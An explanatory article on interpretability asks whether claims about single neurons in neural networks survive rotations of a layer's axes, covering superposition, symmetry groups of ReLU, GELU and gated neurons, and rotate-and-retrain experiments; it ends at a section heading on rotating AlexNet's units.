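# Do claims about single neurons survive a change of basis?

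## What a claim about a neuron says, and what changing the basis means

An artificial neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Interpretability researchers study these intermediate numbers to explain how a network gets from its input to its output. They often pick out one number in one layer, call it a neuron, and report that it encodes a concept such as a curve, a cat's face or the days of the week.

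In a well-known example of a claim about a single neuron, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) reported a neuron that responded to cat faces in a network trained without labels. By 2023, researchers at OpenAI had used the language model GPT-4 to write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL.

A neuron is one coordinate of a point in a space, and rotating the axes changes the coordinates without moving the point. Some networks compute exactly the same outputs after such a rotation. A finding about neuron 137 might therefore be a fact about the network or an accident of the choice of axes.

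### Layers, axes and rotations

For one input, such as a photograph, a layer produces a list of d numbers, h = (h₁, …, h_d), called the activation vector. Often d is in the hundreds or thousands. When d = 2, the vector is a point on graph paper, and the plane geometry of lengths and angles also applies to larger d. The set of axes along which the numbers are measured is called the basis.

A unit is any single coordinate of the activation vector, in any basis. A neuron is a unit in the network's own basis, at a layer where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces every negative coordinate with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for layers with a privileged basis, one whose axes the architecture makes special. Its example of a space without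 a privileged basis is word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words at its input.

A direction is a vector w in the same space, which we can scale to length 1. Its reading on an input is the dot product w·h = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d, a weighted sum of all the units. A single unit is the special case where w has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere.

We turn the axes by multiplying each activation vector h by an orthogonal matrix R. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry of Rh is the dot product of one row of R with h. A square matrix is orthogonal when its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Equivalently, RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, so Rᵀ undoes R. Some orthogonal matrices reflect or reorder the axes instead of turning them, but we use "rotation" for all of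 them below.

### Three claims in one sentence

The evidence needed for "Neuron 137 encodes cats" depends on what the claim means. It can mean that the neuron responds selectively to cats, that an observer can tell from its activation whether a cat is present, or that changing its activation changes how the network responds to cats.

The 2011 claim about a "cat neuron" is a claim of selective response. Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million YouTube frames, then showed it 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated cats from the rest. The best neuron classified about 75% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no cat" every time. Choosing the best neuron and threshold on the test images inflates its score, but the best neuron in an untrained copy of the network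 reached only 66.0%, so selection explains little of the gain. The neuron did respond to cats, though its nickname obscures the fact that it misclassified a quarter of the images. Le and colleagues did not compare it with other directions in the same layer.

A stricter standard for a selectivity claim is that the neuron fires on all instances of the concept and on nothing else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied this standard to 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had the highest confidence scores. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test strings that fitted its description, and only 50% of the strings it fired on fitted the description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of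 Independence.

Researchers usually read a concept from a layer with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from activation values. A probe's success is weaker evidence about any particular neuron than it looks, because once a probe has enough neurons, it hardly matters which ones they are. When Huang and colleagues trained probes on single neurons, probes on neurons with a matching description scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.29 for probes on randomly chosen neurons. With 16 neurons per probe, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69.

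Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a related problem in multilingual BERT, a language model with 768 units at each layer's output. They ranked the units by how much information each seemed to carry about a grammatical attribute, such as number or tense, and then trained probes on the top-ranked units. In roughly half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one type of probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than another type did with the ranking it had produced, so a good score in those cases reflects the probe rather than the ranking.

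Testing the causal claim requires an intervention. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The year after 2000 is", recorded a neuron's value, and ran the same prompt about 2023 with the recorded value swapped in. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons picked by GPT-4's descriptions did no better than neurons picked at random (descriptions of numbers were the exception). Neurons picked by correlation with the concept did much better, but it took hundreds of them, and the team found no task on which one neuron was enough. These results come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and a handful of tasks, so they don't rule out causal neurons elsewhere, but they do show that a confident description is poor evidence of a causal role.

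Antverg and Belinkov also found that how well units predict a concept can differ from how much the model uses them. Ranking units by differences in average activation did not excel with probes, but it selected units that the model used more than those selected by probe-based rankings. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, defines a feature as something that must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Many published findings about neurons establish only that the neuron predicts the concept.

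### Cats and cars on two axes

A layer with two units is enough to see what a rotation does to all this. Suppose unit 1 reads 1 when a photograph contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and unit 2 does the same for cars. A cat gives the activation vector (1, 0) and a car gives (0, 1). Now rotate by 45 degrees:

R = (1/√2) [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

The cat vector becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the car vector becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The second rotated unit has the value 0.71 for both, so it responds equally to cats and cars. The concept is still present in the layer, however. Applying the same rotation to the old cat direction w = (1, 0) gives Rw = (0.71, 0.71), and the last column below shows the readings along Rw.

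| Photograph contains | Original units | Rotated units | Reading along Rw |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| a car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 |

The readings along Rw match the original unit 1 exactly. This holds for every rotation, every direction and every input, because

(Rw)·(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = wᵀh = w·h.

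The rotated units detect cats less accurately. If the four kinds of photograph are equally common and we score each unit as Le and colleagues did, by its accuracy at the best threshold, the original unit 1 detects cats with 100% accuracy and each rotated unit with 75%. Rotated unit 1 outputs zero both for an empty photograph and for one with a cat and a car, and rotated unit 2 gives the same output for a cat as for a car.

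In the original coordinates, the rotated units measure (cat − car)/√2 and (cat + car)/√2. Elhage and colleagues use the same example to explain what they mean by a feature, saying that cat and car seem to be features while cat+car and cat−car seem to be mixtures of features. Geometry alone does not support that preference, because the two pairs are equally good as sets of axes. If one pair is right, the reason must be something else, such as the nonlinearity, the training data or what later layers do with the numbers.

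### Four operations that share a name

People speak of "changing the basis" for at least four different operations.

An analyst can describe any layer of any network along other axes, writing Rh where the network computes h, without changing the network. A true statement about neuron 137 stays true, because the neuron still gives the same readings. But if units along randomly rotated axes look just as cat-like, the finding has not shown that neuron 137 lies along a special axis.

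Someone can also alter the weights so that the function stays the same. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the simplest case, a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Rotate the first layer's output by an orthogonal matrix O and let the second layer undo it:

f(x) = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x

The edited file produces the same outputs as the original, so testing the outputs can't reveal which file one has. But the first layer's units now hold different numbers, and unit 137 in the edited file may have nothing to do with unit 137 in the original. Elhage and colleagues make the same argument for word embeddings with any invertible matrix M, including those that aren't rotations. A nonlinearity between the two layers rules out most such edits, because ReLU would turn the −0.71 in the example into 0 before the next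 layer could use it.

A third operation is to rotate a layer and retrain the layers after it, which tests whether they can learn to use the new axes. Brown and colleagues took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the first layer's values, just before the nonlinearity, by a random orthogonal matrix, froze that layer and retrained everything after it, then did the same with the second layer and so on. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as when they left the same layers at random, untrained weights. So this network depended on its axes, at least for the random rotations they tried.

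Finally, one can train a second model from another random start and compare the two. The networks may turn out to be rotated versions of each other, even though no one applied a rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) distinguishes the "convergent basis hypothesis", that training tends to arrive at similar axes each time, from the "arbitrary basis hypothesis", that separate runs arrive at similar geometry with arbitrarily rotated axes.

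*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different starts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions, called features. Between 0% and 8% of these features had a correlation above 0.5 across two copies, depending on the place in the model. After the best-fitting rotation, the share was between 15% and 51%. The paper concludes that rotation accounts for most of the difference between copies. That seems generous given these numbers, but rotation plainly accounts for a good part of the difference.

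A result about one of these operations does not necessarily hold for another. Even if later layers cannot adapt to a random rotation, separate training runs may find different axes. Brown and colleagues found that their networks depended on their axes, but that separately trained networks did not share them.

### Superposition

Mixed units also occur among a trained network's own neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neuron 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting something that cats and cars share, they generated images that excite it strongly. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small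 language model, according to a summary in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

In the cat and car example, rotating back by 45 degrees fixes a polysemantic unit by separating the two concepts again. This works because there are two concepts, two axes, and a right angle between the concepts. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) states formally that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot represent them with an orthogonal basis.

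Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing extra features causes interference, because an active feature also produces a reading along its neighbours' directions. This matters less when features are rarely active, because they are then seldom active at the same time. Large layers have room for far more features than the two-dimensional example suggests, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

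Superposition is a less certain explanation for polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. The neuron basis may also be more useful than the theory suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that tracing a model's computation through individual neurons works as well as tracing it through sparse-autoencoder features, and uses equally few parts.

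### What a rotation preserves

Any quantity that one can compute from dot products alone survives a rotation, provided that the directions involved rotate too. Lengths and angles are of this kind. So is linear decodability, the accuracy that a linear probe can reach from the whole layer: replace the probe's weights w with Rw and it makes the same prediction on every input. (A probe that pays a penalty for each unit it uses is an exception, because Rw may need more units than w did.)

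Removing a direction works the same way. To delete w from an activation vector, one subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it, leaving h − (w·h)w. Rotating the result gives

R(h − (w·h)w) = Rh − ((Rw)·(Rh))Rw,

which is what one gets by deleting Rw from the rotated vector. If the next layer's weights rotate as well, the network's output changes in exactly the same way as before. Setting a rotated *unit* to zero is another matter. Zero the second rotated unit on a photograph of a cat, translate back, and the vector is (0.5, −0.5): half the cat is gone, and minus half a car has appeared.

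The scores that researchers use to compare two networks divide in the same way. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a Procrustes measure, which finds the orthogonal matrix that best aligns the two sets of activations, so rotating either set doesn't change the result. If the alignment can only reorder units, the measure becomes a one-to-one matching of neurons, which does depend on the axes. *Soft Matching Distance* points out that a rotation-invariant measure cannot detect a change of basis. A high score on such a measure is therefore not evidence that two networks have matching neurons.

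The table applies to rotations in general. Reordering the axes is a milder change because it only renumbers the units, without changing their behaviour.

| Quantity | After a rotation | In the cat and car example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an activation vector | preserved | the cat vector has length 1 before and after |
| Angle between two activation vectors | preserved | cat and car stay perpendicular |
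| Linear decodability of a concept from the whole layer | preserved | weights (0.71, 0.71) now read cats as well as (1, 0) did |
| Effect of removing a direction that rotates with the layer | preserved | removing Rw erases the cat and leaves the car intact |
| Ranking of units by accuracy on a concept | altered | for cats, 100% and 50% become a tie at 75% |
| Selectivity of unit *i* | altered | unit 2 read 0 for a cat and 1 for a car, and now reads 0.71 for both |
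| Sparsity (how few coordinates are non-zero) | altered | the cat vector goes from one non-zero coordinate to two |
| Top-activating examples of unit *i* | altered | for unit 2, from any photograph with a car to only those with a cat and a car |

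## Which rotations a nonlinear layer permits

In the two-layer linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x, the second layer can undo more than rotations of the first. It can undo any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect some other matrix A⁻¹ reverses:

W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x

The matrix A can stretch the axes or tilt them towards one another, as well as rotate them. A claim about a single unit therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of A. Given any direction w in the layer, an editor can choose an A whose first row is w, and unit 1 of the edited network then computes w·h. If a linear probe can detect cats from the layer's activations, the editor can turn unit 1 into a cat detector, or spread that information across every unit, without changing the network's outputs.

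Most layers put a nonlinearity between the two matrices. They compute W₂σ(z), where z = W₁x + b₁ is the pre-activation vector, b₁ is a vector of constants called the bias, and σ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each coordinate separately. If we apply A to z, we must now undo it after σ.

### Why ReLU blocks the 45-degree rotation

We can apply the matrix R from the cat and car example just before a ReLU. Pre-activations can be negative, so unit 2 can now have the value −1, which we can think of as evidence against a car.

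| z | ReLU(z) | Rz | ReLU(Rz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) |
| (1, 0), a cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 1), a car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |

The problem first appears in the second row, where ReLU alone would set the −1 to zero. Rotating first moves part of the −1 into the first coordinate as a positive number, which ReLU leaves unchanged. No matrix can turn (0, 0) into (0.71, 0), because every matrix maps the zero vector to zero.

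The next layer also cannot recover ReLU(z) from ReLU(Rz) with a matrix C. The second row requires C to send (0.71, 0) to zero, so C must give zero weight to the first rotated unit. But then C cannot distinguish (0.71, 0.71), the cat, from (0, 0.71), the car. Adding a bias to the next layer does not help, since the first row forces that bias to be zero.

### The maps that do get through

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices survive this test for a given nonlinearity. They define the intertwiner group of σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which there is an invertible matrix B with

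σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

For each A in the set, applying A before the nonlinearity has the same effect as applying some linear map B after it. The set is a group, because combining two of its maps, or undoing one, gives another map in the set.

Nearly all the examples use two kinds of matrix. A permutation matrix P reorders the coordinates, and a diagonal matrix D multiplies each coordinate by its own number. The first three columns of the table follow Godfrey and colleagues' results, and the last shows which permitted maps are rotations, here meaning orthogonal matrices.

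| Nonlinearity | Permitted A | Matching B | Permitted rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity, σ(t) = t | every invertible matrix | A | all of them |
| ReLU | PD, where D has positive entries | A | reorderings only |
| sigmoid, σ(t) = eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ) | P | A | reorderings only |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | P | A | reorderings only |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to e^(−t²/2) | PD, where D has entries ±1 | A without its minus signs | reorderings and sign flips |
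| power, σ(t) = tᵏ with k ≥ 2 | PD, where D has non-zero entries | A with each entry raised to the power k | reorderings and sign flips |

A ReLU layer with two units permits exactly two rotations, one that changes nothing and one that swaps the units. A layer with d units permits d! rotations, which only renumber the neurons.

The reason is short enough to give. Differentiate both sides of σ(Az) = Bσ(z) with respect to the coordinate zⱼ. For output i, the result is

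σ′(aᵢ₁z₁ + … + aᵢ_d z_d) · aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · σ′(zⱼ),

where aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are entries of A and B, and σ′ is the slope of σ. Suppose row i of A has two non-zero entries, aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ. Hold zⱼ still and vary zₖ. The right-hand side stays the same, but the left-hand side changes, because the slope of a nonlinear function is not constant. So each row of A can have only one non-zero entry, and A must be a reordering combined with a rescaling. Whether the rescaling may use any positive number, only ±1, or only 1 depends on the particular σ.

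The result predates interpretability research on large networks. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it classical and traces it to papers by Sussmann in 1992 and by Chen and colleagues in 1993. The paper also covers tanh, an S-shaped function that permits sign flips as well as reorderings because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).

The definition matches A with a matrix alone, but real layers also have biases, which give a sigmoid network slightly more freedom than the table shows. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the next layer can compensate for a sign flip in a sigmoid neuron's input by negating that neuron's outgoing weights and adding their old values to the biases. Biases still don't let neurons be mixed.

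### What the group says about the axes

Godfrey and colleagues prove that the intertwiner group of ReLU consists of exactly those invertible matrices that map the set of rays from the origin along the positive coordinate axes to itself. Conversely, they prove that if every matrix in the group maps some finite set of rays to itself, then each ray in that set lies along the positive or negative half of a coordinate axis.

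A two-dimensional example shows the converse. The ray through (0.71, 0.71), which stands for "cat plus car", has two non-zero coordinates. Doubling the first neuron's scale moves it to the ray through (1.41, 0.71), tripling moves it to the ray through (2.12, 0.71), and other scales give infinitely many more rays. Rescaling a neuron can change the length of a vector along an axis, but not its direction. The edits a ReLU layer permits are therefore enough to determine where its axes are.

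To make such an edit in a deep network, one applies a permitted Aᵢ at each hidden layer and cancels it in the next. For ReLU, where B equals A, the new weights and biases are

Wᵢ′ = AᵢWᵢAᵢ₋₁⁻¹ and bᵢ′ = Aᵢbᵢ,

except that the first layer has no earlier map to cancel and the last layer gets no new one. For a single neuron, this means multiplying its incoming weights and its bias by some c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c. Godfrey and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny pair of networks that have no biases:

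W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 2]], W₂ = [[3, 0], [0, 1]]

W₁ = [[0, 2], [1, 0]], W₂ = [[0, 3], [1, 0]]

Both networks compute (3·ReLU(x₁), 2·ReLU(x₂)). Neuron 1 responds to the first input in one network and to the second input in the other, so a finding about "neuron 1" has to come with the weights file it describes.

Rescaling also changes the angles between activation vectors, which rotation preserves. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. If we double the first neuron's scale, they become (2, 0) and (2, 1), about 27 degrees apart, and the network's outputs do not change. Angles between activation vectors in a ReLU layer therefore depend partly on a choice of scale, but a neuron's accuracy at its best threshold does not. Godfrey and colleagues note that training with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces this scaling freedom, but their analysis does not cover weight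 decay.

ReLU depends on the choice of axes because it acts on each coordinate separately, but not all nonlinearities do this. A radial activation multiplies the whole vector by a factor that depends only on its length. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so such a layer permits every rotation, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) uses activations with a partial version of this property to shrink networks. The method rotates a layer so that a few units carry most of the important information, then removes the others. With ReLU, the network would have to keep the inverse rotation as an extra operation before the nonlinearity, which would still act on the original axes.

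*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the same point with experiments on networks whose activation functions have special axes that can be rotated away from the standard ones. The learned activation vectors lined up with the activation function's axes, wherever those pointed. This rules out the order in which the computer stores the numbers as the explanation and shows that the nonlinearity is a cause of the alignment, at least in those networks.

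### Gated neurons in current language models

Most recent open language models use a neuron with two inputs instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, study 12 such models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. Each neuron has a gate weight vector w_gate, a linear input vector w_in and an output vector w_out. For an input x, its activation is

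a = SiLU(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x),

and it adds a·w_out to the layer's output. SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is another smooth relative of ReLU, and this design goes by the name SwiGLU. (The Gemma models use GELU in place of SiLU.)

Only the gate reading w_gate·x passes through the nonlinearity. The reading w_in·x simply multiplies the result, so for any non-zero number c,

SiLU(w_gate·x) · (c·w_in·x) · (w_out/c) = SiLU(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x) · w_out.

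If the linear input has a bias, c must multiply the bias too, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out. The gate can't be rescaled this way, because SiLU is nonlinear. Doubling a gate value of 1 gives SiLU(2) = 1.76, whereas doubling the output gives 2·SiLU(1) = 1.46. Neurons can be reordered as long as each neuron's three weight vectors move together. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* gives the resulting group as all reorderings combined with non-zero rescalings, where each neuron can have its own scale.

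The number c can be negative, unlike in a plain ReLU neuron. Suppose a neuron's gate reading is 2 and its linear reading is 3. Its activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. With c = −1, the linear reading becomes −3 and the activation −5.28, but w_out also changes sign, so the layer's output stays the same. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) explains that in an ungated neuron, a sign flip would have to pass through the nonlinearity, which works only if σ(−t) = −σ(t).

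Researchers who label a gated neuron from the texts with the highest activations describe only one side of it. Flipping the neuron's sign makes the same procedure return the texts that used to have the lowest activations. Weight decay cannot determine the sign, because flipping it leaves the size of every weight unchanged. Gerstner and Schütze stress that strongly negative activations are a normal part of how these neurons work. When the gate reading is large, the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector depending on the sign of the linear reading.

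Gerstner and Schütze avoid the problem by using quantities that the flip does not change. They compare weight vectors by their cosine, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two directions agree. The cosine between w_in and w_out keeps its sign because both vectors flip together. When the gate is open, a neuron with a positive cosine strengthens what its linear input detects, and a neuron with a negative cosine weakens it. The cosine between w_gate and w_out changes sign, so they use only its size. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative at the end, and no change of sign convention could reverse that result.

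According to *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplying w_in by c and dividing w_out by c divides the gradient for w_in by c and multiplies the gradient for w_out by c. A ranking of neurons by the size of either gradient therefore depends partly on their scales, and can differ between two files that compute the same function.

The next table collects what an editor could change about one neuron while keeping the network's function the same for every input.

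| Property of a neuron | ReLU | GELU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| its number in the layer | free | free | free |
| the scale of its activations | free | determined | free |
| the sign of its activations | determined | determined | free |
| the axis it lies on | determined | determined | determined |

GELU permits rescaling only approximately. Godfrey and colleagues measured the error on inputs t drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a large factor λ, the typical gap between GELU(λt) and λ·GELU(t) is about 0.127λ, a little under a fifth of the typical size of GELU(λt). So rescaling a GELU neuron changes the function, but by much less than rotating the layer would.

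### Rotating a trained layer and retraining the rest

These results concern exact repairs by the next linear map. In a deep network, training might find an approximate repair that uses several later layers. Rotate-and-retrain experiments test whether it does.

Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the training set, reaching about 87% accuracy. They then chose a layer and applied a matrix to its values just before the ReLU. Each unit in an image network is a channel, a detector applied at every position in the image, and the matrix mixed channels without moving positions. The matrix was either a random member of the ReLU intertwiner group, which combines a random reordering with random positive rescalings, or a random orthogonal matrix. They froze the network up to that layer, trained the later layers for another 50 passes, and called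 the loss in accuracy the rotation penalty. Across 10 random seeds, the penalty was significantly smaller for members of the group than for orthogonal matrices.

This comparison controls for disruption, because both matrices scramble the numbers that the next layer receives, and training has to adapt to the new ones. Only one of the two changes can be repaired perfectly, and the network recovered better from that one.

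Brown and colleagues' rotated classifier did about as badly as one with untrained layers, and its errors were larger when the rotations reached later layers. Because the main procedure rotated one layer after another, the damage might have accumulated, so they also ran a version that rotated and froze only one layer at a time. The error still rose significantly, and more so for deeper layers. Rotating the first few layers did relatively little harm, which fits earlier findings, cited in the paper, that vision networks lose little performance when their early layers are random.

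These two experiments are not fully independent, because both use versions of the same small architecture on the same data set, and Davis Brown is a lead author of both papers. Neither shows how a large language model would respond.

An older experiment appears to contradict them. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They froze it up to a layer called pool5, applied a random rotation to that layer's output, then reset the three remaining layers to random weights and retrained them. The original network had 50.3% accuracy. Retraining raised this to 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the rotation lowered the accuracy of the retrained network by 0.2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues report one figure for each condition and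 no error bars, so even that difference may be noise.

The results agree once we look at where each rotation happens.

| Experiment | Order of operations | Exact repair by the next weights | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | weights, rotation, ReLU, next weights | none | larger penalty than for permitted maps |
| Brown and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | weights, rotation, ReLU, next weights | none | error similar to untrained layers |
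| Zhou and colleagues, scenes | weights, ReLU, pooling, rotation, next weights | yes | 51.7%, against 51.9% without rotation |

In AlexNet, the rotation Q came after the ReLU had acted on the original axes. The next operation was a weighted sum, so its weights could absorb Q, as in a linear network. Zhou and colleagues show that the same holds for the whole upper part of the network, since if g processes the original activations, then g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) gives identical results on the rotated ones. Retraining only had to find weights about as good as those that absorb Q.

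So the network depends on its particular axes where the nonlinearity acts, but the layer that receives the output can work equally well with other axes. A researcher who reports that a network does or does not tolerate rotation should say whether the rotation came before or after the nonlinearity. The AlexNet result also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether neurons line up with concepts, because the rotation that lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points sharply reduced the number of units that matched a labelled concept.

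### What a determined axis does not settle

The intertwiner group describes edits that preserve the function for every possible input. More edits may preserve it on the inputs a network actually receives. Suppose a layer's pre-activations are always between 1 and 5 on photographs, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. An editor could rotate them, add a bias large enough to keep the rotated values positive, and have the next layer subtract the bias and undo the rotation. The outputs would change only for inputs unlike any photograph.

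*Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes this condition precise with the idea of a used axis. Roughly, a task uses a ReLU neuron's axis if the task's inputs fall on both sides of the neuron's threshold and the result affects later layers. The paper proves that when a task uses every axis in a layer, two networks whose activations match up to a linear map on both sides of the nonlinearity must also match axis by axis. This guarantee doesn't cover a neuron that never crosses its threshold. Researchers can test whether a task uses a particular ReLU neuron's axis with little compute by counting how often its pre-activation is positive or negative on relevant data, then checking that removing the neuron changes the output.

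Changes that only approximately preserve a layer's function are harder to rule out. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vectors entering a layer often lie close to a space of much lower dimension than the layer itself. Two sets of weights can then agree closely on all of those vectors and differ widely elsewhere. The exact group therefore includes only the changes that certainly preserve the function, and other changes may make no practical difference on real data.

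Even where every axis is in use, the theorem gives little evidence about whether individual neurons represent concepts. The intertwiner group depends only on the nonlinearity and the number of units, so it is the same for a trained cat classifier, a classifier trained on random labels, and an untrained network with random weights. In all three, no permitted edit can mix neuron 137 with its neighbours, even though that neuron has learned nothing in the untrained network. Godfrey and colleagues suggest only that their theorem might justify studying individual neurons, and they treat the question as one for experiment.

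Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 shows that a network's function can determine a neuron's axis without the neuron representing a single concept. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so its function determines this neuron's axis as firmly as any other, yet the neuron responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. A ReLU layer would fix the axis of a neuron that measured "cat minus car" just as firmly as the axis of one that measured "cat".

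## What happens to concept labels when the axes are rotated

An architecture can fix a layer's axes without giving any neuron a meaning, so researchers need an experiment to find out whether concepts tend to lie along those axes. They label the units of a layer, rotate the layer, label the rotated units in the same way, and compare the two sets of labels. Two well-known attempts reached opposite conclusions, largely because the researchers judged the labels differently.

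### Judging a direction by its top images

A common way to label a unit is to find the images that activate it most and look for something they share. If φ(x) is the activation vector for image x and eᵢ is the axis of unit i, these are the images with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started with this method, then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and looked at the images with the largest φ(x)·v.

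Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layer. They first used a network trained on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and test images the network had not seen in training. The top images for one unit shared a diagonal straight stroke. The top images for random directions looked just as coherent, and those for one direction shared a loop at the lower left. They got the same impression from AlexNet with photographs. They concluded that a layer's own axes are no better than random ones for inspecting it, and that the whole space of activations carries the meaning.

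They judged all this by eye from a few printed rows of images, and reported no outside raters or scores. Some of their captions were also broad. They described one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", which fits many sets of digits because of the "or".

The top images along almost any direction would probably look alike. Suppose the activation vectors for each digit form a tight cluster. In any direction we pick, some cluster lies furthest along, and the top images come from that cluster. We would get a row of similar 2s even from a direction that plays no special part in the network. The top images are also a tiny fraction of the data, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain how the layer behaves on the rest.

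### Scoring units against labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the visual impression with a measurement over a whole data set. It treated each unit, again a channel, as a way of marking the pixels that belong to a concept, and scored how well the unit marked them.

1. Take a set of labelled images. Bau and colleagues merged several collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.
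2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position. This gives a coarse map of where in each image the unit responds.
3. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data set.
4. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold.
5. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
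6. If the unit's best IoU is above 0.04, give the unit that concept as its label.
7. Count the distinct concepts among the labels, so that two lamp units count once.

The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient for small concepts but strict for large ones. If a unit and a concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, the unit reaches 0.04 when only 7.7% of its marked pixels show the concept. That is about 15 times better than marking pixels at random, but it means that 92% of the pixels marked by the "lamp detector" don't show a lamp. If the concept instead covers 12.5% of the pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% can't exceed 0.04 even when every marked pixel is correct. The best units score far above the cut-off. In the longer version of the study, Zhou and colleagues report IoUs above 0.25 for bus and aeroplane units in networks newer than AlexNet.

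Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels are therefore most reliable in conv5, the layer used for the rotation test.

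### Rotating 256 units of AlexNet

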